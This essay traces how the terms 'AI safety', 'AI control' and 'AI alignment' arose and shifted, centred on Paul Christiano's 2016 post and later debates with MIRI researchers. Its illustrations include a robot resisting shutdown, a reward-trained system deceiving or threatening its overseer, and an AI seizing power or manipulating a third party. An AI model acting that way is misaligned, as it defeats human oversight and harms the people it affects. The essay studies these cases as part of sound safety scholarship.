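# Paul Christiano's 2016 post on the terms "AI safety", "AI control" and "AI alignment"

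## The problem and its names before the post

*AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* is a short blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, published on 19 November 2016. According to the machine-written abstract in its bibliographic entry, the post treats the three terms as names for increasingly specific problems, with safety the broadest and "value alignment" the narrowest. Christiano had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), which lists five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning and gives his affiliation as UC Berkeley. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of very capable AI, calls him a researcher at the AI laboratory OpenAI in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk. The post did not announce a new name, and Christiano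 went on calling his main problem "AI control" and adopted "AI alignment" only in 2017.

### What needed a name

The rival names all refer, more or less, to the same worry, that a capable AI may pursue something other than what its makers want. The AI need not be conscious or spiteful for this to happen. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described the worry in terms of optimisation in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on the website Edge. A designer gives a system an objective, and the system picks the actions that score best on it. Suppose the system can affect n features of the world and the objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. Because the objective ignores the other n − k features, the system will often push them to extreme values if that slightly improves its score. If people care about one of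 those features, the outcome can be very bad even though the system did exactly what its objective specified. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), a research agenda from MIRI, describes a small, harmless case of the problem. In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported on a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) whose task was to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein worry that a system more intelligent than its programmers would find many more such solutions, and that testing it beforehand would not reveal them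 all.

### Bostrom's control problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "control problem" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the problem of how to control what a superintelligence would do. A superintelligence is a system smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom analysed the control problem using the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a principal hands a task to an agent that has its own interests and knows things the principal does not.

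Bostrom distinguished two principal-agent problems in building a superintelligence. The first arises among humans, because whoever pays for the project needs the engineers to carry it out in the sponsor's interest. John Danaher, in a chapter summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, illustrates the general difficulty with a person who hires someone to find a house. The agent wants the fee, will not have to live in the house, and can lie about how many properties he visited. Economists and lawyers know a good deal about such cases, and there are familiar but imperfect remedies, such as paying company managers in shares.

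The second principal-agent problem is between the developers and the AI they build. Russell illustrates it in a later essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with a household robot that has to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, the robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Bostrom considered this principal-agent problem new and exceptionally hard, and thought developers would have to solve it before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards they might be unable to constrain it.

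Even careful readers defined the control problem differently. Danaher equates it with the second principal-agent problem alone, while *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, divides it into both principal-agent problems. This difference matters less than what Bostrom accepted as a solution. He described two families of methods. Capability control limits what an AI can do, for instance by "boxing" it, which restricts its contact with the outside world, or by setting tripwires that shut the project down. Motivation selection tries to give the AI goals that suit people. Under this scheme, an AI that would do harm if it could, but is securely boxed, counts as at least partly controlled.

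MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his views on Arbital, an explanatory website. Its entry *AI alignment* objects that "control" sounds adversarial, as if a rocket already points the wrong way and someone has to wrestle with it. The entry also objects to "AI safety", because engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up. Staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge, and the entry holds that good behaviour should be part of an AI's design in the same way. The entry does not mention that Bostrom's definition, read literally, applied to no existing system, because none was superintelligent.

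### From "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI"

MIRI's own name for the problem, "Friendly AI", was older than Bostrom's. The institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its stated purpose up to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It released a first public version of *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* defined the field as the study of how to get AI systems that make real-world plans to act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them. This definition concerned behaviour and left open how builders would achieve it. The word "friendly" suggested the narrower idea of a machine with a kind disposition, so it drew attention to which values to put in and away from methods such as boxing.

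The term "value alignment" is older than most of its users knew. Shapiro and Shachter wrote *User-agent value alignment* (2002) for a symposium on safe learning agents held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Like Bostrom, whose book came twelve years later, they started from the principal-agent problem, with a user as the principal and a technological artifact as the agent. The artifact has a limited range of perceptions and actions, and it and the user do not even share a way of framing the task. They identified conditions necessary for trust between the two and proved that it is always possible to create them, with a proof that shows how. Few people cited the paper. Its artifact was much more limited than the machines that worried Bostrom, but the structure of the problem is recognisably the same.

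Russell wrote about the value alignment problem in his Edge comment of 14 November 2014. He proposed that AI researchers aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" rather than pure intelligence, and he expected the problem to arise even for fairly unintelligent systems that work among people. His term therefore had an advantage over Bostrom's, since researchers could study the problem in household robots or self-driving cars. It also identified the source of the problem as a mismatch between the machine's objective and ours.

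It can wrongly suggest, however, that the solution is a robot that wants what humans want. Russell points out in the later essay that nobody needs a robot that wants coffee. He proposes a two-player game between a human who knows the reward function (the rule that scores outcomes) and a robot that does not. The robot's payoff is exactly the human's reward, so it has to learn from the human what the human likes. Its uncertainty also gives it a reason to leave its off-switch working, because a human who presses the switch is probably preventing something that the human would dislike. By the time of that essay, at least, Russell used the two terms together, with "AI control problem" for the task of keeping arbitrarily intelligent systems under human control and "value alignment" for the thing most likely to go wrong.

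MIRI changed its vocabulary in the same weeks. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, says it moved from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November 2014. By his account, Russell and MIRI both wanted a replacement for "Friendly AI" and disliked "the control problem", and Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation.

Bensinger's reasons for preferring a term without "value" in it concern scope. MIRI had always meant "Friendly AI" to cover the full technical problem of making powerful systems safe and possible to aim, but the name suggested that the work was about loading the right values into a machine. "Value alignment" would have invited the same reading, so MIRI wanted a more neutral term. It also wanted to keep researchers out of moral philosophy. One of its later illustrations is the task of getting an AI to produce two strawberries that are identical down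 to the cells without causing anything strange or disruptive. Defining success at this task requires almost no theory of the good, but the task is still technically difficult.

The new word first appeared in print in the first version of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, which MIRI's *Revisions* page dates to 23 December 2014. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and they break the task into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct the inevitable mistakes in its first version. Only the second question is about values in the ordinary sense. Most of the agenda's research topics fall under the first, which fits Bensinger's explanation well. The agenda still refers to beneficial goals, though, and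 by MIRI's next agenda, in July 2016, "aligned" had become shorthand for aligned with the interests of the operators, so MIRI had dropped its old term without settling whose interests counted.

Accounts differ slightly on who took the word "alignment" from whom. The Arbital entry credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem", but only as a name for the part of the work that concerns an AI's preferences. In reply to the LessWrong question *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a commenter, davidad, traces the word from Russell's November 2014 comment to Bensinger, then to Yudkowsky in 2015 and Christiano in 2016. He leaves open whether Russell got the phrase from the 2002 paper. Christiano remembers first seeing the word in Russell's "value alignment" and believes MIRI first used it in the December 2014 agenda. Bensinger says the word was passed on in conversation, whereas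 davidad says it was passed on through a published text. The dates are consistent with both accounts, because Russell's comment appeared within the four weeks in which Bensinger says MIRI changed its terminology.

Bensinger's version is somewhat uncertain. Nate Soares, the co-author of the agenda, skimmed one telling of it and said that it did not quite match his recollections. Russell also used the phrase "the control problem" freely afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with his supposed dislike of it. The accounts agree that MIRI got the word from Russell, by one route or the other, and that Russell and MIRI meant different things by it. Bensinger says that they had already understood "Friendly AI" differently, with Russell taking it to concern an AI's goals and MIRI taking it to concern good results by any technical means.

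### Christiano's "AI control"

Meanwhile, Christiano was writing about much the same problem under the name that MIRI had rejected. His entry for *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, last edited in February 2016, describes the blog as speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems and mentions a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He later explained that he used "AI control" to mean the problem of making an AI try to do what its user wants. This is close to Bostrom's second principal-agent problem, but it isn't restricted to superintelligence.

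Christiano's fullest early statement is the essay *Scalable AI control*, which Arbital also hosts. The essay suggests that he liked the term because he wanted research that people could do on existing systems, and because he expected "scalable AI control" to be more widely acceptable than substitutes such as "the superintelligence control problem" or "omni-safety".

The essay begins with the aim of getting AI systems to do what we want as well as they can. More exactly, Christiano wants to minimise any extent to which AI systems can pursue some other set of values more effectively than they can serve ours. Such a gap could open if engineers become very good at building systems that maximise a simple measurable signal, but human values are hard to express in that form. The best systems would then serve proxies for what people want, and the proxies might not be good enough.

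Under this definition, a gap could exist however well the engineers did their work, because human values might be harder to satisfy than simpler ones. Christiano therefore compares systems on the intermediate goals that many different values share. He thought catastrophes would mostly come from AI systems failing to pursue these shared goals effectively on our behalf, so solving the problem for these goals alone would already be good news.

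Christiano did not think that such a gap existed yet, so he wanted "scalable" methods, which would keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems became more capable. Two methods that fail this test illustrate the idea. In the first, the user rewards a learning system by pressing a button. If the system is asked to plan a party and has become better at parties than the user, it will produce a plan that looks good to the user but may not be good. Because it is trained to maximize the reward and not the user's approval, it may also learn to deceive or threaten the person with the button. In the second, a car learns to drive by copying a human expert. It will copy the human's delay of some hundreds of milliseconds before reacting to brake lights, and it will never drive much better than a person, however much the learning improves.

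By Christiano's definition, the copying car is a failure of AI control because it leaves a gap between how useful AI is to us and how well it performs in general. The car is not out of control and threatens nobody, but it performs worse than a less restricted system could. Christiano's use of "control" therefore differed from the ordinary meaning, which suggests restraint, and from Bostrom's, which included boxes and tripwires.

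Christiano allowed that any method would need some adaptation. He would accept one that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, but not one that relied on insights nobody had yet had. He was fairly optimistic, and guessed that doing nothing would be enough for the progress that actually occurred. But he compared himself to an engineer designing safety features for a future car, who gains nothing by assuming that the car will be safe anyway.

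MIRI's researchers took up Christiano's argument under their own label, "alignment". *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) cites him for the point that if the techniques for aligning a system do not scale with its intelligence, large gaps will open between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently. By then, people were using "control" and "alignment" for almost the same research. On 14 November 2016, five days before his post on the three terms, Christiano was still using "AI control" in *Handling destructive technology*, which discusses whether solving AI control would merely put off the need for global coordination.

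## The three terms of 2016 and the change of name in 2017

In his post of 19 November 2016, Christiano described three of the competing terms as nested, with AI safety containing AI control and AI control containing value alignment. This account is second-hand, based on the machine-written abstract, davidad's history of the term and Christiano's later comments on his own usage.

AI safety is the broadest of the three terms. According to the abstract, all three problems concern the risks posed by AI, and safety includes the other two "and more". The abstract has no examples of what else safety includes. Presumably it also covers harm from an AI that tries to help but makes a mistake, and harm from an AI that does exactly what a criminal asks.

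In the abstract, AI control means getting an AI to attempt "the right thing" by stopping it from pursuing the wrong one. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, davidad gives the problem a medium scope and describes the aim as AI systems that "don't competently pursue the wrong thing". This second description differs slightly from the first, because an AI could meet it by doing nothing, whereas the first requires the AI to attempt the right thing.

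Value alignment is the narrowest of the three problems. Christiano recalled in 2018 that he had used "the alignment problem" to mean the problem of understanding how to build AI systems that share human preferences or values. He counted clarifying those preferences as part of the problem, so some of the work would be about people rather than machines.

An earlier essay, *Scalable AI control*, helps to explain why Christiano placed value alignment inside control. One way of organising research that he considers there is to pick out subproblems that a successful approach to control would probably have to solve. One of his examples is value learning, in which an AI works out what people value. He thought it might matter much more in future systems than it did then. On this view, value learning is one likely part of control. He also recommends studying what he called the steering problem: given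 black-box access to human-level abilities, could someone write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities? A well-motivated assistant can be very useful to an employer without sharing the employer's outlook on life, and this is roughly how control differs from value alignment.

The scheme ranks problems by how broad they are and doesn't rank AIs by how safe they are. An AI that satisfies a narrow label can still fail a broader one.

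### Four test cases

Four invented cases illustrate the boundaries between the three terms. They apply Christiano's definitions as given in the later accounts, but the cases and verdicts are not his.

Suppose a fraudster has an AI write thousands of convincing letters to pensioners, and the AI obeys him. This is a safety problem, because a powerful AI has made the fraud cheaper and larger. Whether it is also a failure of control depends on how control is defined. Christiano later explained that he had meant an AI that tries to do what its user wants, and by that definition control has succeeded. By the abstract's wording, "the right thing", it has failed, because cheating pensioners is wrong. Value alignment is ambiguous in the same way, since the "human preferences" could be the fraudster's or everybody's. Christiano's explanation makes the user's wishes the standard, so the obedient AI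 is probably a problem of safety alone.

A capable AI with bad aims could be locked in a secure computer that prevents it from affecting anything outside. Building such a computer is safety work, and the AI does no harm as long as the lock holds. Value alignment has still failed, because the AI's aims are bad. Another commenter in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* makes a similar point, that safety without alignment is conceivable if boxing works.

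Under this scheme, it is unclear whether the boxed AI is under control. Christiano said he took the term from Bostrom, who counted boxes among the methods of control. The boxed AI also more or less meets davidad's version, because an AI that can affect nothing is not pursuing its aims competently. It fails the abstract's version, because it is still attempting the wrong thing. *Scalable AI control* has two definitions, which give opposite results here. The more exact one concerns the gap between how well AI can serve our values and how well it can serve others. A perfect box reduces both to nothing, so the gap closes for this one AI. The plainer definition requires an AI to do what we want to the best of its abilities, and the boxed AI does nothing for anyone.

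Teaching an AI its user's values is part of value alignment, but an AI that learns those values correctly may not share them. A good confidence trickster knows what his victims want. Similarly, a system that cares only about its reward would be better at manipulating the person with the reward button if it understood that person well. Correct learning therefore does not show that the AI is under control, or even that value alignment has succeeded, because the AI must also act on the values it has learned.

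MIRI chose its own term with this confusion in mind. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a MIRI staff member gives another reason for avoiding "value alignment". The phrase can suggest that humans and AI systems both have values and that the task is to bring them together, but in ordinary speech people associate "values" with humans more than they do "goals" or "preferences".

The fourth AI follows its user's instructions without sharing the user's values. It might obey, as many employees do, because it gets something in return. This AI meets the definition of control but not that of value alignment, so it shows most clearly why Christiano needed two terms. However, it may stop obeying once it no longer gains by it, and the reported definitions do not require an AI to keep trying to do what its user wants. The word "instructions" can also mislead. An AI that carried out Midas's request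 to the letter would follow his instructions but would not do what he wanted, so it would fail at control.

### The email thread

Christiano still used the term "AI control" after the post. In *My recent posts*, a roundup of about a month's writing, he says he is continuing to write about it. He lists the post on the three terms in one line near the end, under "Terminology and concepts". In the next line he mentions designing "aligned AI", so he was already using the adjective, apparently for the general goal and not only for the narrow problem of values.

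Christiano had used the older name for his blog, "AI control". The Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, lists 41 essays under the blog's entry. But several people had told him that they disliked "the control problem", and he sympathised. One of them, Bensinger, objected to his use of "control".

In 2017 Bensinger started an email thread with about a dozen people who often used the term, many of them from MIRI. Around April 2018, Christiano wrote that the thread had taken place about a year earlier, which suggests spring 2017. Bensinger proposed that everyone use "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem", arguing that most people already used the terms roughly that way. Christiano, who was on the thread, had published a post a few months before it that treated control and alignment as different problems, one contained within the other.

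Bensinger later clarified that he meant what Bostrom called the second principal-agent problem, between developers and their AI. This suited Christiano, who had been using "control problem" in that sense and thought it the most useful of the concepts. He said he had no strong feelings about terminology and went with the others' consensus. He began writing "alignment" instead of "control", and moved his blog from ai-control.com to ai-alignment.com.

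He also came to think that he had misunderstood what Bensinger intended. Part of the misunderstanding is easy to reconstruct. Christiano reasoned that if an agent is trying to do what its principal wants, the principal-agent problem is solved. But a principal can also solve it by keeping an untrustworthy agent under guard, which was among Bostrom's methods. People on the thread could therefore agree that "alignment" should refer to the second principal-agent problem and still disagree about whether boxing an AI counted as alignment.

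### The case for a new name

Christiano's comments record Bensinger's objection to "control" but not his reasons. Arbital gives two arguments that were current around MIRI: "control" sounds adversarial, and "AI safety" suggests something added to the engineering. The first argument was probably about design as well as tone, since the same entry recommends a "nonadversarial principle" as one of its basic principles. On this view, builders have already made a mistake if they have to struggle against their own machine.

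This argument applies especially well to Christiano's usage. He counted a car that copies a human driver, delays included, as a failure of "AI control", though the car was not resisting anyone. "Alignment", which Arbital compares to pointing a rocket in a particular direction, at least implies nothing about whether the machine resists.

The argument against "safety" is weaker. According to Arbital, the work does not divide into building an advanced AI and then making it produce good outcomes. Much ordinary safety work does divide this way. For example, car makers are right to fit seat belts even though a seat belt does nothing until something else has gone wrong. Christiano had also never offered "AI safety" as the name of his main problem, so the objection to it gave him no reason to give up "control".

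James Miller, who teaches undergraduates about these risks in an economics course at Smith College, says in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* that he much prefers "safety", because people unfamiliar with the subject find it far clearer. In the same discussion, davidad traces the word "alignment" to a phrase of Russell's, but points out that Russell never used the word consistently and eventually settled on "the problem of control", which appears in the subtitle of his 2019 book. Russell moved toward "control" in the same years that Christiano moved away from it.

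### The loss of confinement

In 2018 Christiano wrote that the terms "control problem" and "alignment" differ slightly in meaning. He described the control problem as coping with the possibility that an AI will have different preferences from its operator. Alignment is one approach to that problem, in which the difference is avoided altogether. Putting the AI in a very secure box would also deal with the control problem, but it is not alignment. He thought there was a tentative consensus in favour of avoiding the difference.

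He had already explained his worry about restraint in *Prosaic AI control*, an essay he published on the same day as the post on the three terms. The essay is about the possibility that people will build human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. In it he imagines a learning system that runs an organisation to maximise profit. While the system is weak, the law can govern it, and the shareholders can collect the profits as long as they keep control of its hardware and reward signal. As the system improves, it may become much more powerful than its owners or the police.

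Developers could respond by handicapping such systems enough to keep effective control over them. But anyone who handicapped their systems less would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might quickly overtake the honest majority. Christiano thought that people could probably handle this situation, though with a significant risk of trouble. Boxes may still be useful, but competitors will be tempted to weaken them to gain an advantage, which is a good reason to prefer an AI that needs no box.

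The people who discussed the new name noticed that it might exclude confinement. Christiano mentions a compromise that defined the problem as coping with an AI that is not trying to do what we want, either by giving it the right incentives or by limiting the effects when its aims are wrong. This definition included confinement, since a secure box limits the effects. He seems to place this proposal in the discussion about adopting "alignment". He also says that after the question came up on the forum LessWrong in April 2018, another thread more or less settled on a very similar definition. The participants decided not to worry much about the choice, since both versions covered nearly the same problems in practice.

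The definition Christiano published in April 2018 nevertheless left out confinement. When a forum republished it later that year, he said he should have updated it first. Many readers learned the narrower meaning from him partly because he had not made that revision.

How much meaning was lost in replacing "control" with "alignment" depends on whose definition of "control" is used. Christiano's recollections are not quite consistent. In 2018 he gave confinement as the difference between the terms, but in a comment some years later he explained his old "AI control" as getting an AI to try to carry out its user's wishes, which is almost exactly how he now defines alignment. On the second account, only the word changed. His essays from before the change fit this account better, since they are about making AI systems useful and contain little about confining them. The loss was more serious for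 readers of Bostrom, who had learned that boxes and tripwires were one of the two main families of methods and might now hear that "alignment" was just a new name for the same problem. Researchers later reused the term "AI control" for work on keeping an AI from causing serious harm even if its aims are bad.

### From the innermost problem to the middle one

Christiano's 2016 post used "alignment" for the narrowest of its three problems, building AI systems that share human values. From 2017 he used the word for getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants, which is roughly what the 2016 post called "control". Under the 2016 terms, an AI that followed instructions without sharing its user's values was under control but not aligned. A year later, Christiano could have called the same AI aligned if it was really trying to do what the user wanted.

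The match with the old middle problem is only rough, because of the doubt about boxes. The old innermost problem, working out what people value, still needed solving after it lost its name. Christiano wanted a separate term for his own problem partly to distinguish it from that one.

The new name also appears in texts that he wrote before the change. *My recent posts* lists the essay on prosaic AI under the title *Prosaic AI control* and describes it as an argument about AI control research. The version that a forum republished in 2018 has "AI alignment" in those places, above a note giving the original date of 19 November 2016. One cross-reference near the top still refers to "a possible stance for AI control". This version has the same date as the post on the three terms, but uses "alignment" for a different problem than the post does in its reported definitions.

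The bibliographic entry for the post on the three terms similarly lists it under "AI Alignment", the blog's later name, next to the 2016 date. A reader could easily conclude that Christiano had already adopted the new name when he wrote the post, and so date the change a year too early. This possibility is an inference from the entry, and Christiano does not mention anyone who has made the mistake.

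## How wide "alignment" should be

Christiano set out his new meaning of "alignment" in a short essay, "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", on 7 April 2018. He defined an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this property intent alignment. He knew that other people used the word much more widely. The essay began an argument about how broad the meaning should be, which recurred several times over the following years.

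### The assistant who buys apples

Christiano explained the definition by comparing the AI to a human assistant who is trying his hardest to do what H wants. The assistant would be no less aligned if he misunderstood an instruction, overlooked a side effect because he knew too little about the world, failed to see that H would mind it, or even built an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Knowing everything about H would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned, because the word describes his motives and not his knowledge or ability.

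Suppose A thinks H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The sentence "A is trying to do what H wants" then has two readings. On the *de re* ("about the thing") reading, it is false, because H wants oranges and A isn't trying to get them. On the *de dicto* ("about what is said") reading, it is true, because A is trying to get whatever H wants and is mistaken about what that is. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so A is aligned despite buying the wrong fruit.

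An aligned A would also try to learn H's tastes in the way H wants. It would decide whether to ask about the fruit based on how much the choice matters, how sure it already is and how annoying H would find the question. It could get this wrong too and still be aligned.

The *de re* reading comes naturally to many people. One commenter imagined an AI that runs simulations containing conscious, suffering beings because it has misjudged its user's values. His first thought was that such an AI is trying to do something he doesn't want. Christiano agreed that his phrase was ambiguous. In the same exchange, he said that an AI that effectively pursued someone's long-term values might take power from that person in the short term, to expand faster and keep them safer. Under his definition, he would call this AI aligned but not "corrigible", meaning roughly that it would not leave people in a position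 to correct it.

Christiano admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise". It is unclear how words like "trying" and "motive" apply to an AI. He thought it was a mistake to say that an AI is trying to achieve whatever its training optimised it for, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and most people are not trying to maximise it. He considered "what H wants" an even worse problem, and counted clarifying it as part of alignment. He meant "wants" in an idealised sense, which allows for H being wrong about his own wishes. The definition also stops making sense for very simple systems, such as a program that recognises digits, which is useful but isn't trying to help anyone.

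The difficulty with "trying" remains because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, the most advanced AI systems have. Much research therefore uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". An AI that obeys only for a reward could meet this definition while the reward lasts.

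### Two wider definitions

Yudkowsky's much broader definition on Arbital covers all research into building advanced AI whose operation leads to "good outcomes in the real world". "Advanced" and "good" are placeholders for ideas that people still dispute. The definition even includes estimates of how quickly an AI might gain capability after it passes certain thresholds, which is not directly about motives. By this standard, the apples count slightly against A, because H ends up with the wrong fruit.

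Bensinger's definition falls between these two. He defines the alignment problem as finding a way to use artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities or better) for at least some ambitious, high-impact purposes without inadvertently causing anything terrible, as judged by the operator's explicit and implicit preferences. This is easier than building an AI that can safely do everything its operator could want, but harder than getting an AI to do roughly what the operator has in mind, because the operator will not have thought of every way things could go wrong.

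Bensinger wanted an aligned system to fail gracefully when its developers had overlooked something. If they made a moral error by their own standards, the error should not automatically lead to a catastrophe. He left conflicts between humans out of the definition, and acknowledged that an AI would therefore count as aligned if it destroyed the world for developers who sincerely wanted that. Anyone who thought such developers were likely would need a stronger definition.

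The essay *what is it to solve the alignment problem* also emphasizes safe use. Under its definition, people can solve the problem by controlling superintelligent systems and getting the work they want from them, even if those systems never share human values. The author calls this "somewhat deviant", but thinks a focus on shared values is conceptually unclear, unnecessarily ambitious, or both. Unlike Christiano's definition, this definition allows confinement.

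### Motivation and competence

When a forum republished Christiano's essay later in 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote a defence of it that several readers found especially clear. Shah compared two ways of dividing the task of building AI that does what we want. In the more familiar one, researchers first define the behaviour they want and then work out how to get it. He took Christiano to be proposing the other, in which researchers first build an AI that is trying to do what we want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

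Shah argued that this second division puts the major, urgent difficulty into one part. An AI that is trying to help will make mistakes, but he thought these were much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Under the familiar division, a slightly wrong definition can lead to a very bad outcome once a powerful system optimises for it. Under the second, he expected small shortfalls in competence to cause only small problems, and hoped the same was true of small flaws in motivation. Humans also show that good motivation is possible. It is easy to imagine a person who sincerely wants to help, but not one who could work out the optimal behaviour for someone else's goals. Shah conceded that his division was informal and that researchers had done little work within it.

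Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, agreed that the division was useful but not that it separated urgent problems from less urgent ones. He was particularly worried that AI systems might corrupt human values while trying to help. They could give people so much power so quickly that human moral development could not keep up. They could invent something much more addictive than today's video games, or answer a request for moral advice with a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. An AI could do any of this without bad motives, so under Shah's division these are failures of competence. Dai objected that if "alignment" means motivation, and everyone calls alignment the urgent problem, people will conclude that the other problems can wait.

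Christiano accepted much of this criticism. He said it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and that he should not have objected to the broad definition on the grounds that some of the problems it covers are less urgent. He didn't think it obvious that alignment mattered more than other parts of AI safety, but he wanted to be able to discuss it separately. He later partly withdrew the concession and said the essay's wording basically reflected what he meant. His point was that the narrow definition picks out one high-priority problem, while the broad one mixes important problems with less important ones.

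Christiano based his priorities on rough estimates. He put the chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 "subjective" years at more than one third, and guessed that in those cases misalignment would destroy about 20% of the value of the future. One third of 20% gives an expected loss of a little under 7%, or about 0.3% per year. He thought work on how society's values change might be ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai thought the risk from corrupted values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that time.

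Dai and Christiano disagreed less in practice than these figures suggest. Dai estimated that about 20 researchers were working mostly on motivation and none on the corruption of values. He argued that even if the corruption of values was a ten times smaller risk, at least two people should work on it. Christiano was happy with a ratio of ten to one, which by Dai's count also meant adding two researchers.

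Christiano still worried about the problem after leaving it out of his definition. In December 2021 he told Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, that by alignment he meant, more specifically, "intent alignment". When Filan asked about other dangers from AI, Christiano said that, of those in the early transition to AI, he was most scared that humanity's thinking about what it wants would go down a bad path. People who had ended up with the wrong values would be content with them, so nobody would be left to notice the mistake and try again.

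### Which meaning came first

Dai also argued that MIRI's wider meaning deserved priority because it was older. "Friendly AI", the term that "alignment" replaced at MIRI, had included the problem of understanding what users really value. He suspected that more people had learned the word from MIRI than from Christiano, since Yudkowsky had recently explained his version on Sam Harris's popular podcast. A reader who knew only MIRI's meaning might hear that someone was cautiously optimistic about Christiano's work on alignment and conclude that a much larger problem was close to being solved.

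Christiano replied that MIRI had often used the word narrowly. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he considered equivalent to his own definition for practical purposes. He said that almost all the problems people discussed as alignment problems were also problems of intent alignment. Dai answered that "reliably" suggests some success. Most people would say that an assistant who comes home with oranges pursues H's good more reliably than one who comes home with apples. The agenda's wording is compatible with either view.

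Christiano's better argument against the broad definition was that it excludes almost nothing. If alignment is whatever helps AI produce good outcomes, it includes work on sharing the benefits of AI. It also includes AI ethics, and even work on making AI more capable, if they make good outcomes more likely. Most researchers believe their work does some good, so nearly all of them could say they work on alignment.

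Dai suggested limiting the term to problems that AI makes much worse or that better AI design could help solve. Bensinger later proposed separating alignment from capability. Under this proposal, research is more about capabilities if it helps AI do cognitively harder things, and more about alignment if it makes the outcome more desirable at a given level of difficulty. This answers part of Christiano's objection, since work that simply makes AI more powerful no longer counts as alignment, although AI ethics and the sharing of benefits still do.

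The two sides nearly agreed on names. Dai first suggested keeping "alignment" for the broad field and using "AI motivation" for Christiano's problem. Christiano thought that most existing uses of "alignment" would then have to change, and that "AI motivation" sounded like the study of what motivates AIs. He proposed "beneficial AI" for the broad field and "alignment" for the narrow problem. Leaving history aside, Dai thought this was the best choice, and he would have accepted it if everyone could coordinate on the change, but that did not happen.

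The argument resumed in a later thread about whether "AI alignment" was just a new name for AI existential safety, the work of reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. One participant said that it was, and that people in the community had called their work "AI safety" when they meant existential safety, then needed a new word once that term became diluted. Dai maintained that "alignment" clearly had a broad meaning from the start. Christiano first replied that the Arbital entry was written well after other uses of the word, then learned that it was older than he had thought and accepted it as evidence of early broad usage. He still denied that the broad meaning had ever been the clear or agreed one. In an early talk by Yudkowsky, for example, the problem seemed to be about an AI's goals.

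Bensinger eventually gave up on getting everyone to use "alignment" the same way. He recommended specifying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when the difference matters. Outcome alignment means that the AI's effects on the world match what is good. He added that if there were no word for this, it would be very important to invent one, because people ultimately care about outcomes.

### Testing the definitions

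In 2018 Christiano gave Bensinger a list of mistakes that an AI might make and asked which ones he would count as alignment failures. Two of them show clearly how the definitions differ. In one, an AI can avoid wasteful competition with a rival AI by agreeing that both will pursue a compromise between their values. It knows that it may misjudge the terms, but takes the risk because of competitive pressure and makes a binding agreement that people later recognise as a poor one. In the other, the AI understands consciousness no better than we do. Under similar pressure, it runs simulations that people would ultimately judge to contain enough suffering to count as a catastrophe.

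Dai gave a third useful case in his exchange with Shah. Alice's AI is aligned with Alice, and she uses it to manipulate Bob because she thinks she would benefit.

The table applies the three definitions to these cases and to the apples. The entries in the last two columns are inferences from Bensinger's and Yudkowsky's definitions.

| Case | Christiano: is the AI trying to do what its operator wants? | Bensinger: does it avoid disaster by the operator's standards? | Yudkowsky: is the outcome good? |
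|---|---|---|---|
| Buying apples for someone who prefers oranges | Yes | Yes | Not quite |
| Making a poor bargain with a rival AI | Yes | Depends on the size of the loss | No |
| Running simulations that contain great suffering | Yes | No, if the operator would object on reflection | No |
| Manipulating Bob on Alice's behalf | Yes | Yes, if Alice does not mind | No |

Christiano said that none of the mistakes on his list were alignment problems. People would face these questions whether or not they built AI, and would probably need different techniques to answer them. An AI may well solve some of them, but he compared this to an AI proving a famous mathematical conjecture, which would not make the conjecture an alignment problem.

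He allowed one exception. If an AI took control of the world from people and then could never resolve such questions, he would probably call that a failure of alignment. This fits awkwardly with his definition, because an AI could take control while mistakenly believing that its operator wanted it to.

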